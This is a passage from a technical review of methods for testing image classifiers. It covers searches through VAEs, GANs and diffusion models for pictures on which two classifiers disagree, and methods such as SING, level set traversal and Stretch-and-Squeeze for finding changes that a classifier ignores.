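SINVAD, by Kang and colleagues, searches for pictures using a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder, which turns a latent vector back into a picture. SINVAD changes the latent vector, and the decoder turns the result into a picture resembling its training data. Kang and colleagues searched both pixels and latent vectors for a picture with a given degree of unfamiliarity to a classifier. Both searches succeeded, but the pixel search produced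 static, while the latent search produced a recognizable digit.

To compare two classifiers N and N′, SINVAD looks for the picture with the lowest value of

(2 + N's confidence in c − N′'s confidence in c) × distance from the starting picture

where c is the class that N′ assigned to the starting picture. It rejects any picture that N also puts in class c. If N's confidence in c falls to 0.1 while N′'s stays at 0.9, the factor in brackets is 1.2. If both fall to 0.1, it is 2. A picture that changes both classifiers can therefore still win, but only if it is less than 60% as far from the starting picture as one that changes N alone.

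Kang and colleagues tried this on photographs of house numbers, with a nine-layer network and the larger VGG-19. They suggest that if many of the resulting pictures had grey backgrounds, one could infer that one of the networks has difficulty with grey backgrounds. But they show only a few examples and call the results "far from conclusive". According to *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), VAEs also generally lack the expressiveness that complicated photographs require.

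### DiffGAN

*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead. A GAN has a generator, which turns a random latent vector into a picture, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated pictures more realistic. Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained their GAN on the classifiers' test pictures and on rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred and brightness-adjusted copies of them.

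DiffGAN is a black-box method, meaning it uses only the classifiers' outputs. It can therefore test a classifier that a company offers over the internet without releasing the weights. Without gradients, it relies on an evolutionary search:

1. Draw 100 random latent vectors of 100 numbers each.
2. Generate a picture from each vector, show it to both classifiers, and save every picture that they put in different classes.
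3. Score each vector for disagreement and for diversity.
4. Keep the best vectors, mix pairs of them, change some numbers at random, and return to step 2 until the time is up.

The disagreement score is the distance between the two classifiers' lists of probabilities, plus 1 if their top classes differ. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifiers' probabilities are (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). The distance is only 0.03, but the top classes differ, so the score is 1.03. Probabilities of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.45) are much further apart, but the top class is the same, so the score is 0.57. The search therefore ranks the first case higher, even though the classifiers nearly agree and each gives the two classes almost equal probabilities. The disagreements it finds can include such near-ties, which are weak evidence of what the classifiers rely on.

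The diversity score measures how much a picture's pixels differ from those of the disagreements already found. In a one-hour test on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, searching for disagreement alone produced 109,146 pictures, searching for diversity alone produced 14,538, and the full method produced 80,700. The full method's pictures scored 2,397 on a standard measure of variety. Those from the search for disagreement alone scored 739, which means many of them were near-duplicates.

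Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested eight pairs of classifiers, four trained on handwritten digits and four on CIFAR-10. The classifiers in each pair differed in architecture, training data, optimizer or training settings, and their accuracies were between 0.24 and 3.68 percentage points apart. On average, DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements in the same time as the baseline, DRfuzz, which repeatedly alters existing pictures. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one pair of digit classifiers to almost nine for one CIFAR-10 pair.

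A disagreement is of little use if the picture shows nothing recognizable. DiffGAN discards pictures that the discriminator rejects or whose structural similarity to the nearest training picture is below 40%. Three people then judged samples of what remained:

| Dataset | Pairs judged | Recognizable pictures, DiffGAN | Recognizable pictures, DRfuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 80% to 91% | 75% to 82% |
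| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 71% and 78% | 58% and 67% |

Even after filtering, more than a fifth of DiffGAN's CIFAR-10 pictures were unusable. The similarity filter also favours pictures close to existing ones, which is a drawback because a new kind of picture might be what separates the classifiers.

One experiment suggests that the disagreements DiffGAN produces follow a pattern. Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple machine-learning model, to predict from a picture which of two digit classifiers would be right. For one pair, it was correct 87% of the time after training on DiffGAN's pictures, compared with 78% after training on DRfuzz's. Always choosing the second classifier in this pair, which was right more often, would have been correct about three quarters of the time, judging from larger samples of the same kinds of pictures. The random forest therefore seems to use features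 of the pictures that predict which classifier fails, although nobody has described them.

### How DiG-IN steers a diffusion model

The pictures in these experiments were at most 32 by 32 pixels, and each dataset needed its own GAN. Text-to-image diffusion models can generate large, realistic pictures of many subjects. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes diffusion models as the standard tool for making realistic changes to a picture that change a classifier's output. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) use one such model, Stable Diffusion, to search for pictures on which two classifiers disagree.

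Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, working on a compressed version of the picture that a decoder expands at the end. A text prompt, encoded as a table of numbers, influences every step. To strengthen this influence, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and exaggerates the difference:

noise estimate = ε(prompt) + w × (ε(prompt) − ε(empty text))

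DiG-IN sets w to 3. If the two estimates for one number are 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.5 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1.1.

Augustin and colleagues use a version of this process that has no randomness after the starting noise, so the same inputs always produce the same picture. Every step is also differentiable, so a program can follow the gradient from a classifier's output back through the decoder and all the denoising steps. DiG-IN uses these gradients to adjust three things:

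- the starting noise
- the encoded prompt, with a separate copy for each of 25 denoising steps
- the encoded empty text, also with a separate copy for each step

The user doesn't have to guess what separates the classifiers and describe it in a prompt. The search can move the encoded prompt to values that don't correspond to any sentence.

These inputs add up to about 3 million numbers, compared with 786,432 in the finished picture of 512 by 512 pixels. DiffGAN's search had only 100 numbers to adjust. Since DiG-IN doesn't limit its search to a few numbers, its main protection against adversarial examples is its diffusion model, which has learned to produce natural pictures and to remove noise, including much of the fine noise that fools classifiers.

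This protection isn't perfect, so DiG-IN also takes 16 random crops of the picture, adds a little noise to each, and averages the gradients. Patterns that work only at exact pixel positions contribute little to this average. Augustin and colleagues show that, for a photograph of a finch, using the crops concentrated the gradient on the bird instead of scattering it over the whole picture. The search also makes only 15 adjustments.

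For two classifiers f and g and a class y, DiG-IN maximizes

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where x is the generated picture and p_f and p_g are the classifiers' confidences in y. It begins with random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a", followed by the name of the class. The starting picture therefore usually shows an ordinary example of y, and the search changes it until f is confident in y and g is not.

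### When one classifier stays fixed

The objective rewards disagreement, whether or not f's output stays the same. These invented examples show what can happen:

| Run | Confidence of f | Confidence of g | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.40 → 0.97 | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 → 0.60 | 0.90 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0.58 |

In run 1, f's confidence barely changes, so the change from the starting picture to the final one distinguishes g from f. Run 2 ends with the same confidences as run 1, but both classifiers' confidences have changed a lot, in opposite directions. In run 3, the search lowers f's confidence somewhat and g's by more. All three runs count as progress towards the objective.

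Maximizing the difference comes closest to holding f fixed when f starts out nearly certain. If f's confidence starts at 0.95, it can rise by at most 0.05, and any fall lowers the objective. If it stays above 0.95, the other classes' probabilities total less than 0.05, so they can't change much either. But f's margin may still change a lot, as in the cat-and-dog example.

A user who wants a distinguishing transformation rather than just a disagreement has to record both classifiers' outputs on the starting picture as well as the final one. A penalty on changes in f's output, like the one for pixel searches, can rule out run 3. Run 2 requires a different starting picture, on which f is already confident.

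Even in run 1, the two pictures may differ in many ways. Augustin and colleagues note that small changes to the encoded prompt tend to affect the whole picture, so the object, its surroundings and the viewpoint can all change together. When studying a single classifier, they penalize changes to the background, which a segmentation program separates from the object. The same penalty could make comparisons between two classifiers easier to interpret, but their disagreement objective doesn't include it.

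### Adversarially trained and standard networks

Augustin and colleagues first compared two small vision transformers, one adversarially trained and one trained in the standard way. Both usually classified the starting pictures correctly and confidently. The search then altered the pictures so that the adversarially trained network's confidence in the class rose while the standard network's fell to zero. The objects kept their shape and still clearly belonged to the class, but their surfaces became smooth and cartoon-like.

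This is close to run 1, since the adversarially trained network was already confident. When Augustin and colleagues swapped the networks' roles, the pictures gained richer textures and their shapes changed significantly. Both results suggest that the adversarially trained network relies more on shape and the standard one more on texture, as earlier studies had found with other methods.

The agreement with earlier work is also evidence that the method finds real differences. It doesn't show that smoothing alone would be enough to split the classifiers, because the search may have changed colours and lighting too. Smoothing the surfaces in ordinary photographs and measuring both networks' outputs would test this.

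### The errors of zero-shot CLIP

The most striking results come from comparing ConvNeXt-B and CLIP, two classifiers built in very different ways. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, learned the ImageNet classes from labelled photographs. CLIP can classify pictures without such training, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes the picture and the name of every class, then chooses the name whose encoding is most similar to the picture's.

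The search looked for pictures with a high confidence from CLIP and a low one from ConvNeXt. In four classes, it found errors that follow from the wording of the class name:

| Class | What the picture shows | Result of the search for similar real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles | Partly confirmed: ConvNeXt was also confident for some kinds of waffles |
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge | Confirmed by many pictures |
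| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | Confirmed by many pictures |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space | Few matching pictures |

In each case, CLIP wrongly accepts a picture that matches part of the name but doesn't show the object the whole name refers to. For "waffle iron", the generated picture replaces the appliance with the food. CLIP's confidence stays high while ConvNeXt's falls, so the invariant classifier, CLIP, is the one that is wrong. Looking only for classifiers that react to irrelevant changes would miss this kind of error, because here CLIP fails to react to a relevant change.

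The last column describes a search of LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from the internet. Augustin and colleagues looked for real pictures with queries such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table", then ran both classifiers on the results. This shows that the errors aren't limited to generated pictures, but not how common they are, since they searched for exactly the pattern they suspected. The pictures also aren't an independent sample, because CLIP was trained on part of the same collection and the retrieval tool uses a CLIP network to match text with pictures.

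The evidence of how often errors occur is better for the bridges. ImageNet puts stone arch bridges in the class "viaduct", and CLIP misclassified 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges, or seven of the 50 photographs in that class.

Augustin and colleagues then changed some of these misclassified photographs until CLIP classified them as viaducts, while keeping the background similar. In one case, CLIP's confidence in "viaduct" rose from 0.18 to 0.99. The changes suggested that CLIP separates the two classes by the shape of the arch, when it should use the material. Altering the arch while leaving the stone unchanged is therefore a transformation to test. Augustin and colleagues did not measure how ConvNeXt responds to it.

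Augustin and colleagues also checked whether the disagreements came from a peculiarity of ConvNeXt. They repeated the search with a vision transformer, ViT-B, in its place and found the same errors. They explain this by CLIP assigning a wider range of unusual pictures to a class than classifiers trained on ImageNet do. The result also makes it unlikely that the pictures worked through an invisible pattern that affects only ConvNeXt. But ConvNeXt and ViT-B were both trained on ImageNet's labels, so the disagreements could still come from a peculiarity that all ImageNet classifiers share.

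### Comparing ViT with ConvNeXt

CLIP and ConvNeXt differ in so many ways that a large disagreement isn't surprising. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B are more alike, and the differences between them were subtler:

| Class | Only ConvNeXt-B is confident | Only ViT-B is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | Paintings with prominent blossoms | Realistic pictures without blossoms |
| Shower curtain | Colourful curtains | Grey curtains |
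| Tabby cat | A more distant view without visible eyes | A close-up of a face with large green eyes |

For "goblet", the search produced empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt classified as goblets and ViT as red wine. Augustin and colleagues consider both answers wrong, because ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass. So when two classifiers disagree about a picture, both can be wrong.

These results are weaker than the CLIP errors. Augustin and colleagues describe generating one picture in each direction and report no search for similar real photographs. The vases also differ in both flowers and style, and the cats in both distance and how visible their eyes are, so any of these features could be responsible for the split. Different starting noise might also have produced different pictures.

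### From pictures to a transformation

A generated picture shows only that two classifiers can disagree. As with ModelDiff's groups of pictures, getting from there to a transformation takes further work:

1. Run the search from many starting pictures, and keep the runs in which one classifier's output stayed nearly the same.
2. Look for a change that recurs between the starting and final pictures, and give it a name.
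3. Turn the name into a rule, such as "replace the table top with wood".
4. Apply the rule to new pictures that played no part in the search.
5. Measure the change in both classifiers' outputs, along with a control such as a plastic table top.

For the spoons, one would photograph metal spoons on plastic tables and edit the tables to look wooden. If CLIP's confidence in "wooden spoon" rises and ConvNeXt's doesn't, the edit splits the two classifiers. LAION-5B contains real pictures of spoons on wooden tables, but usually not of the same spoon on another table, so they can confirm CLIP's error without showing that the table causes it.

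Software can help with step 2. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) presents CompCon, which uses a vision-language model to list visual differences between the outputs of two image generators. A language model then describes the prompts that lead to them. For instance, CompCon revealed an age bias in one generator's pictures of people in traditional professions. The same approach could compare the starting pictures of a DiG-IN search with the final ones. *Symbal* (2026) lists other methods that describe in words how two datasets differ or what a classifier's errors have in common. A name produced by any of these programs still has to pass steps 4 and 5.

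*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves the latent vector of a starting picture towards "anchors" from other classes and checks whether a classifier's prediction changes. With two classifiers, one could record both outputs along the same path. If adding the same shift to the latent vectors of many pictures changed only one classifier's output, that shift would be a distinguishing transformation, even if nobody could yet describe what it does.

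New pictures for step 4 should include real photographs, because generated ones carry traces of the generator. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a network learned to tell which of two generators had produced a picture, with an accuracy of at least 99.94% for every pair tested. A study with 69 people found that they were less consistent, so some traces aren't obvious to the eye. One classifier may react to such a trace while the other may not. DiG-IN's starting and final pictures come from the same generator, so comparing them cancels out any trace they share, but not any that the search adds.

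### What the generator cannot draw

A search through a generator can only find differences in pictures that the generator can produce. Stable Diffusion often draws hands and feet badly, so it would be a poor tool for comparing two classifiers of hand gestures. It also lacks some concepts. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a picture into one of a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, Stable Diffusion did not associate the word with dogs and drew a person. They acknowledge that they could miss a blind spot involving something completely unknown to the generator, but say they did not encounter this in their evaluations. This is weak reassurance, because they would usually not notice a blind spot that the search missed.

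Other gaps come from how people train the two kinds of model. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) notes that diffusion models tend to generate pictures similar to their training data. Developers usually avoid training them on rotated, recoloured or blended pictures, because the models would then produce such pictures too, but they often train classifiers on them. If two classifiers differ mainly in how they handle tilted pictures, a diffusion model may never generate one, so rotating ordinary photographs would be a better test.

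The generator may also make some differences easier to find than others. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a different CLIP network from the one Augustin and colleagues tested as a classifier, but the two were trained in similar ways. If both networks place "waffle iron" close to "waffle", a small adjustment to the encoded prompt would be enough to turn the appliance into food. Errors unrelated to the wording of a class name might need many more than the 15 adjustments that DiG-IN makes. A search that finds no disagreement is therefore poor evidence that two classifiers rely on the same features, though repeating it with a different generator would strengthen the evidence.

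## How can one find the changes that a classifier ignores?

The searches with image generators try to make two classifiers disagree. One can instead work in two stages, first finding changes that leave classifier A's output unchanged and then running classifier B on the changed images. The first stage uses only A, so its results can be reused to compare A with any number of other classifiers. However, this stage does not favor changes that affect B's output, so many of them may leave it unchanged too.

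### The null space of the last layer

For the last layer of a network no search is necessary, because simple algebra gives the changes that have no effect. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers f, its features, and the last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights W to get the class scores. (Most networks also add a constant to each score, which makes no difference here.) If a change v to the features satisfies Wv = 0, then

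W(f + v) = Wf + Wv = Wf

so every class score stays the same. The set of all such changes is the null space of W.

In the cat-and-dog example, A's null space contains changes to texture alone, and B's contains equal and opposite changes to shape and texture, as before.

As in the pixel search, each class score rules out at most one direction. ResNet50 computes 2,048 features and, for ImageNet, 1,000 class scores, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions, more than half of the total, without changing any score. The features of real photographs may vary very little in those directions, so this doesn't necessarily mean that half of what the network computes is unused.

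### How SING describes what is lost

A null direction in ResNet50 is a list of 2,048 numbers, which tells a person nothing about what the classifier ignores. Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, translate such directions into the space of CLIP, where one can compare them with text. Their method, Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry (SING), has four steps:

1. Compute the null space of W with a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in feature space and how strongly W responds to each. The directions with no response span the null space.
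2. Take a photograph's features f and subtract the part that lies in the null space. This gives new features f̃ with the same class scores, and f and f̃ form an "equivalent pair".
3. Convert both into CLIP image encodings with a linear map T, fitted beforehand on photographs for which both the features and the CLIP encodings are known.
4. Measure how far the two encodings lie apart, and how far each lies from the encoding of a text.

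For classifier B, a picture with shape 3 and texture 1 has the null part (1, −1). Subtracting it leaves (2, 2), which removes the mismatch between shape and texture but keeps B's score at 4.

The measurements in step 4 give two scores, both in degrees:

image score = angle between T(f) and T(f̃)

attribute score = angle between T(f) and the text − angle between T(f̃) and the text

The text is usually "an image of a" followed by the true class. If removing the null part moves a porcupine's encoding from 70° to 75° away from "an image of a porcupine", the attribute score is −5°, so the null space contained something that CLIP associates with porcupines but the classifier's last layer ignores. Yadid and colleagues want a high image score, because a classifier should ignore backgrounds and poses. They want an attribute score near zero, because the classifier should use whatever identifies the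 class. In their example pictures, attribute scores below about 3° and image scores below about 10° corresponded to barely visible changes.

They compared five networks on 10,000 feature lists each, drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DinoViT, a vision transformer first trained on unlabeled pictures, had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score, and ResNeXt101, a convolutional network, had the lowest. The order stayed the same when they replaced CLIP with another vision-language model, EVA02. DinoViT's attribute scores were typically below 1°, while ResNet50's were larger and varied by class, with porcupines and sports cars among the worst. The worst classes differed between the two networks.

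Part of DinoViT's advantage may come from the size of its last layer. According to Yadid and colleagues' published code, the layer has 1,024 features for 1,000 classes, which guarantees only 24 null directions, compared with 1,048 for ResNet50. Less information can get lost in 24 directions. The ratio of the two scores partly corrects for this, because a small null part lowers both.

In a second experiment, they moved the features of sports cars towards "an image of a jellyfish" while staying inside the null space. They followed the gradient of the CLIP similarity, projecting out any component that would change a class score, until the image score reached 40°. The attribute score for "jellyfish" changed by 5.0° in DinoViT, 9.2° in BiT-ResNet, 11.2° in ResNeXt101, 12.0° in ResNet50 and 12.4° in EfficientNet. The step was the same size for every network, but DinoViT's null space again had far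 fewer dimensions, so this result is also inconclusive.

The translation to CLIP is also imprecise. On 2,000 photographs, the average cosine similarity between translated features and the real CLIP encodings was 0.89, an angle of about 27°, which is several times these attribute scores. Some of this error cancels because the same map translates both members of a pair. Yadid and colleagues also trained classifiers on features before and after translation, and the accuracies before and after had a correlation of 0.97 across models. But this test used only the part of the features outside the null space, whereas SING's scores depend on how well T translates the part inside it.

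SING can still help one choose what to test. Yadid and colleagues used about 1,300 photographs of Arabian camels to measure the angles between DinoViT's translated features and 30 concepts. "Desert" was the closest concept, and removing the null part of the features barely changed the angles. Any information the features contain about deserts therefore seems to lie in the part that influences the scores. One would have to edit the backgrounds of camel photographs and measure the output to find out whether DinoViT relies on that information.

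### Can any picture have these features?

SING's pairs are exactly equivalent, but they are pairs of feature lists, and the changed list may not belong to any picture. Suppose a classifier's last layer has the weights (2, −1) and a picture has the features (1, 3). Subtracting the null part leaves (−0.4, 0.2), and the score stays at −1. A ResNet50 can't produce these features from any picture, because it sets all negative values to zero before averaging the values into features. For a ResNet50, then, this pair doesn't show that the classifier ignores a difference between two pictures.

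Yadid and colleagues checked that null changes leave the class scores almost unchanged, while random changes of the same size shift them noticeably. This check starts from the features, so it can't address the objection. They also turned translated features into pictures with UnCLIP, which generates a picture from a CLIP encoding, but used these pictures only as illustrations. ResNet50 would compute new features from such a picture, which may not give the original scores. The second stage needs a picture to show to B, so one would first have to run the generated picture through A and keep it only if A's scores stay the same.

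Vision transformers have another null space to which the objection doesn't apply. Their first layer uses a linear map to convert each patch's pixel values into a list of numbers. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that this map must have a null space if a patch has more pixel values than the list has entries. For example, if a colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, is converted into a list of 768 entries, at least 2,304 independent directions per patch have no effect. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has only 768 values, so a list of 768 entries doesn't guarantee a null space.

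Adding a pattern from this null space to any picture leaves the input to every later layer exactly the same. In practice, the pixel values must stay within their permitted range, and rounding them to whole brightness steps makes the equality slightly inexact. The bigger limitation is that these patterns look like noise. They prove that real pictures can differ without affecting the classifier, but they don't show which visible features it ignores.

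Pictures can also share a representation when no layer's null space guarantees it. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) shows pictures of a church, golf carts and a flower pot that have nearly the same representation as a photograph of a boy with a tench, a kind of fish, and the transformer put them all in the same class. Finding such pictures requires a search that repeatedly changes the picture and checks the network's response.

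### Walking towards another class at constant confidence

A level set contains all pictures to which a classifier gives the same output, here the same confidence in one class. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, search it by walking from a source picture, such as a goose, towards a target picture of another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while the confidence in "goose" stays high. Their algorithm, level set traversal, repeats these steps up to 400 times:

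1. Compute the difference Δx between the target and the current picture, and the gradient g of the loss for "goose".
2. Remove from Δx the part that points along g, as in Wang and Simoncelli's gradient projection, and move the picture by 1% of what remains.
3. Add a small correction, at most 0.002 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, that raises the confidence in "goose".
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source picture.

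Removing one direction out of so many hardly slows the walk.

Balasubramanian and colleagues took about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and walked from each towards five random targets. The distance to the target in this table is the root of the mean squared difference between pixel values:

| Network | Average confidence on the source | Average confidence on the straight line to the final picture | Final distance to the target | Largest difference in one pixel value |
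|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.029 | 0.75 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.046 | 0.82 |

For the standard networks, including the small vision transformer DeiT-S, the final pictures look just like the targets. For example, ResNet-50 classifies a picture that clearly looks like a terrier as a goose, with almost no loss of confidence. For the adversarially trained networks, traces of the source are sometimes still visible, most clearly for DeiT-S.

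These pictures give only limited information about visible features. If every step covers 1% of the remaining distance, 37% is left after 100 steps, 13% after 200 and 2% after 400. In a test on ResNet-50, the measured distances fell at almost this rate, from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.052 after 200 and 0.008 after 400. The walk is therefore close to a plain blend of the two photographs, with small corrections added. Without the corrections, the final pictures were more than ten times as far from their targets. The terrier at the end is therefore essentially an adversarial example, in which a faint pattern keeps the classifier's answer at "goose".

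Level set traversal differs from a standard adversarial attack in how the classifier's confidence changes between the source and the altered image. When Balasubramanian and colleagues altered terrier-like targets with a standard attack and blended them with source photographs, ResNet-50's confidence was high at both ends and almost zero in between. With level set traversal, it stayed high throughout the blend. Because this happened for arbitrary targets, they describe the level set as star-like, with an arm reaching from the source towards pictures of every other class.

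They also measured the confidence inside triangles formed by a source and two final pictures. It averaged 0.56 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one. They interpret the higher value as a sign that adversarial training makes a network ignore too much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because walks that end further from their targets give higher values. The standard network averaged 0.70 when its walks ended 0.052 from their targets and 0.61 when they ended 0.019 away. The adversarially trained network's walks ended 0.029 away, so distance can explain only a small part of the gap. But the order was reversed for DeiT-S, where the standard version averaged 0.68 and the adversarially trained one 0.59, so the effect may depend on the architecture.

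The search is cheap. On a single graphics card, 400 steps took 102 seconds for a batch of 100 pictures.

### Sampling pictures with the same representation

Level set traversal needs a target, so the user decides in advance what the changed picture will look like. Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026), in *Show Me What You Don’t Know*, let a diffusion model decide instead. They look for realistic pictures x̃ whose representation φ(x̃) in a given network matches the representation φ(x) of an original. The mismatch is the squared distance

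‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖²

Earlier methods trained a new generator for every network. Rousselot and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 14,000 minutes for an ImageNet network, and each picture then takes 0.3 minutes. Their method needs no such training but takes 1.8 minutes per picture, so it is faster overall for up to about 9,000 pictures.

At every denoising step, the diffusion model estimates the finished picture, the network computes a representation of that estimate, and a few gradient steps adjust the noisy picture to bring this representation closer to the original's. Early estimates are blurry, and comparing them with a sharp original led to garish colours and exaggerated textures. Rousselot and colleagues therefore add the same amount of noise to the original and use the diffusion model to estimate it too, so that they compare two equally blurry pictures.

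Exact equality is out of reach, because the search works with finite precision and stops after a finite number of steps. To judge how close the samples come, Rousselot and colleagues report the same mismatch for the most similar photograph in the dataset, and for the original after routine changes such as cropping:

| Network | Originals | Generated samples | Most similar photograph | Original after routine changes |
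|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ImageNet | 273 | 1,225 | 440 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 34.8 | 123.9 | 94.9 |
| ResNet50 | Pictures with conflicting shape and texture | 38.1 | 74.9 | 101.3 |
| Qwen-2B's image encoder | Chest X-rays | 5.5 | 17.8 | Not reported |

The scale differs between networks, so values can only be compared within a row. The mismatch is a squared distance, so taking square roots shows that DINOv2's samples are about half as far from the original as the most similar photograph is, and ResNet50's about 70% as far. These samples are closer than anything in the dataset, but saying they have "the same representation" as the original overstates the similarity.

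The samples show what a representation retains. DINOv2's samples kept the position and orientation of the main object. In the pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they tended to keep the shape. A separate classifier named the correct shape for 25% of the originals and 35% of the samples.

The most worrying example starts from an X-ray of a patient whose heart is on the right side of the body. The method generated pictures with the heart on the left that had a similar representation in Qwen-2B's image encoder. This suggests that the encoder records the heart's position weakly or not at all, which would explain why the full model answers questions about these patients incorrectly regardless of wording. The generated pictures alone are weak evidence, because a diffusion model trained on ordinary chest X-rays will tend to draw the heart on the left.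 The low mismatch between the representations is better evidence, since it was about the same as for patients with typical anatomy. But it comes from a few selected pictures, and a mismatch of 5.5 could still include a small, consistent signal for the side of the heart.

The diffusion model also affects which ignored changes are found. Rousselot and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where they knew which colour combinations the network ignored. Their method matched the representation much more closely than purpose-trained generators did. But when they used a diffusion model trained on a wider range of colour combinations, the samples followed the correct colour distribution less closely. A change may therefore be rare among the samples because the diffusion model seldom produces it, even if the classifier ignores it.

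### Stretch-and-Squeeze

A sample with the same representation may happen to look much like the original. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduces Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that searches for pictures that are as different as possible. It maximizes ("stretches") the distance from a reference picture and minimizes ("squeezes") the change in one chosen unit of the network, usually the raw score of a class such as "cup". The distance can be measured in pixels or in the representation at any earlier layer.

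The method doesn't use gradients. A generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and an evolutionary search improves 50 such lists at a time for up to 500 rounds, which takes about two minutes. Weighting the two goals would require trial and error, so the search ranks candidates by dominance instead. Suppose that three candidates have these values:

| Candidate | Distance from the reference | Fall in the "cup" score |
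|---|---|---|
| P | 200 | 10% |
| Q | 250 | 10% |
| R | 270 | 30% |

Q dominates P because it is further away and its score has fallen no more than P's. Neither Q nor R dominates the other. In such cases the search ranks the candidate with the smaller fall higher, so Q comes first. The best 30% of the candidates determine where the search continues in the next round.

Tausani and colleagues applied this to 77 class scores of an adversarially trained ResNet50, with ten runs for each. The references were synthetic pictures designed to maximize the score. Stretching the pixels produced pictures at an average distance of 271 from the reference, out of a maximum of 388 for pictures of this size. A distance of 271 corresponds to a typical change of 0.7 in each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is larger than the distances produced by rotating, shifting or rescaling the reference. The class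 score fell by 34% on average.

A score that falls by a third has clearly changed, but the references started with unnaturally high scores, and most of the final pictures still scored as high as the top 0.1% of real photographs. A bigger problem is that the search controls only one score. If "cup" falls from 15 to 10 while "bucket" rises from 5 to 12, the classifier's answer changes to "bucket", but the search measures only the fall in "cup". Showing that the whole classifier is invariant therefore requires checking the other scores afterwards.

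The kind of change depended on where Tausani and colleagues measured the distance. Increasing it in pixel space mainly altered brightness and contrast, increasing it in a middle layer altered texture and colour, and increasing it in a deep layer altered the viewpoint or the number of objects. These descriptions are rough, but a simple classifier could identify from the pictures where the search had increased the distance. It was almost always right for a standard ResNet50 and right more than 80% of the time for the adversarially trained one, compared with 33% for guessing. A user can therefore steer the first stage towards the kind of difference that seems most likely to separate two classifiers.

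Turning the pictures into a rule may be harder. Tausani and colleagues collected 500 pictures per layer for the class "chickadee". It took 230 to 340 straight directions to describe most of the variation in these pictures, while a method that allows for curved surfaces estimated only 10 to 30 dimensions. The ignored changes therefore curve through the space of pictures, so adding one fixed pattern to every picture would soon move the pictures out of the region where the score stays high.

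### What to hold equal

The methods differ in what they hold equal and in what they require:

| Method | What stays equal | How closely | Resulting pictures | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SING | All class scores | Exactly, but only for feature lists | Illustrations that may have other scores | Features and last-layer weights |
| Null space of a transformer's first layer | Everything after the first layer | Exactly, apart from rounding | The original with added noise | First-layer weights |
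| Level set traversal | Confidence in one class | Within 0.2 | Close copies of a chosen target | Gradients |
| Guided diffusion (Rousselot and colleagues) | A representation, or the class scores | Closer than the most similar photograph | Realistic | Gradients |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | One class score | Average fall of 34% when stretching pixels | Recognizable to varying degrees, but not photographic | One class score, plus a layer's activity if that layer is stretched |

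These methods all require more than an unchanged label. If two pictures have identical representations, they have identical class scores, which imply identical confidences, which in turn imply the same label, but none of these implications holds in reverse.

Requiring two pictures to have the same representation in the network can be too strict, because it excludes changes that the network represents but doesn't use to classify. Earlier work had found that ResNet50 classifies more by texture than by shape. Rousselot and colleagues found that its final representation still contains information about shape, so the preference for texture must arise in the last layer. A search for pictures with the same representation would preserve the shape and miss this preference. Holding only the class scores equal would let the shape vary to the extent that the classifier ignores it.

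Nearly equal representations don't guarantee similar scores either. If the last layer has the weights (10, 0.1), a change of 0.1 in the first feature alters the score by 1, as much as a change of 10 in the second. A small mismatch can therefore change the output more than a large one. Rousselot and colleagues avoided this problem for two chest X-ray classifiers by matching the class scores directly. In the samples they show, the probabilities of the five diagnoses together differed from the original's by less than one percentage point.

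## Do other classifiers notice the changes that one classifier ignores?

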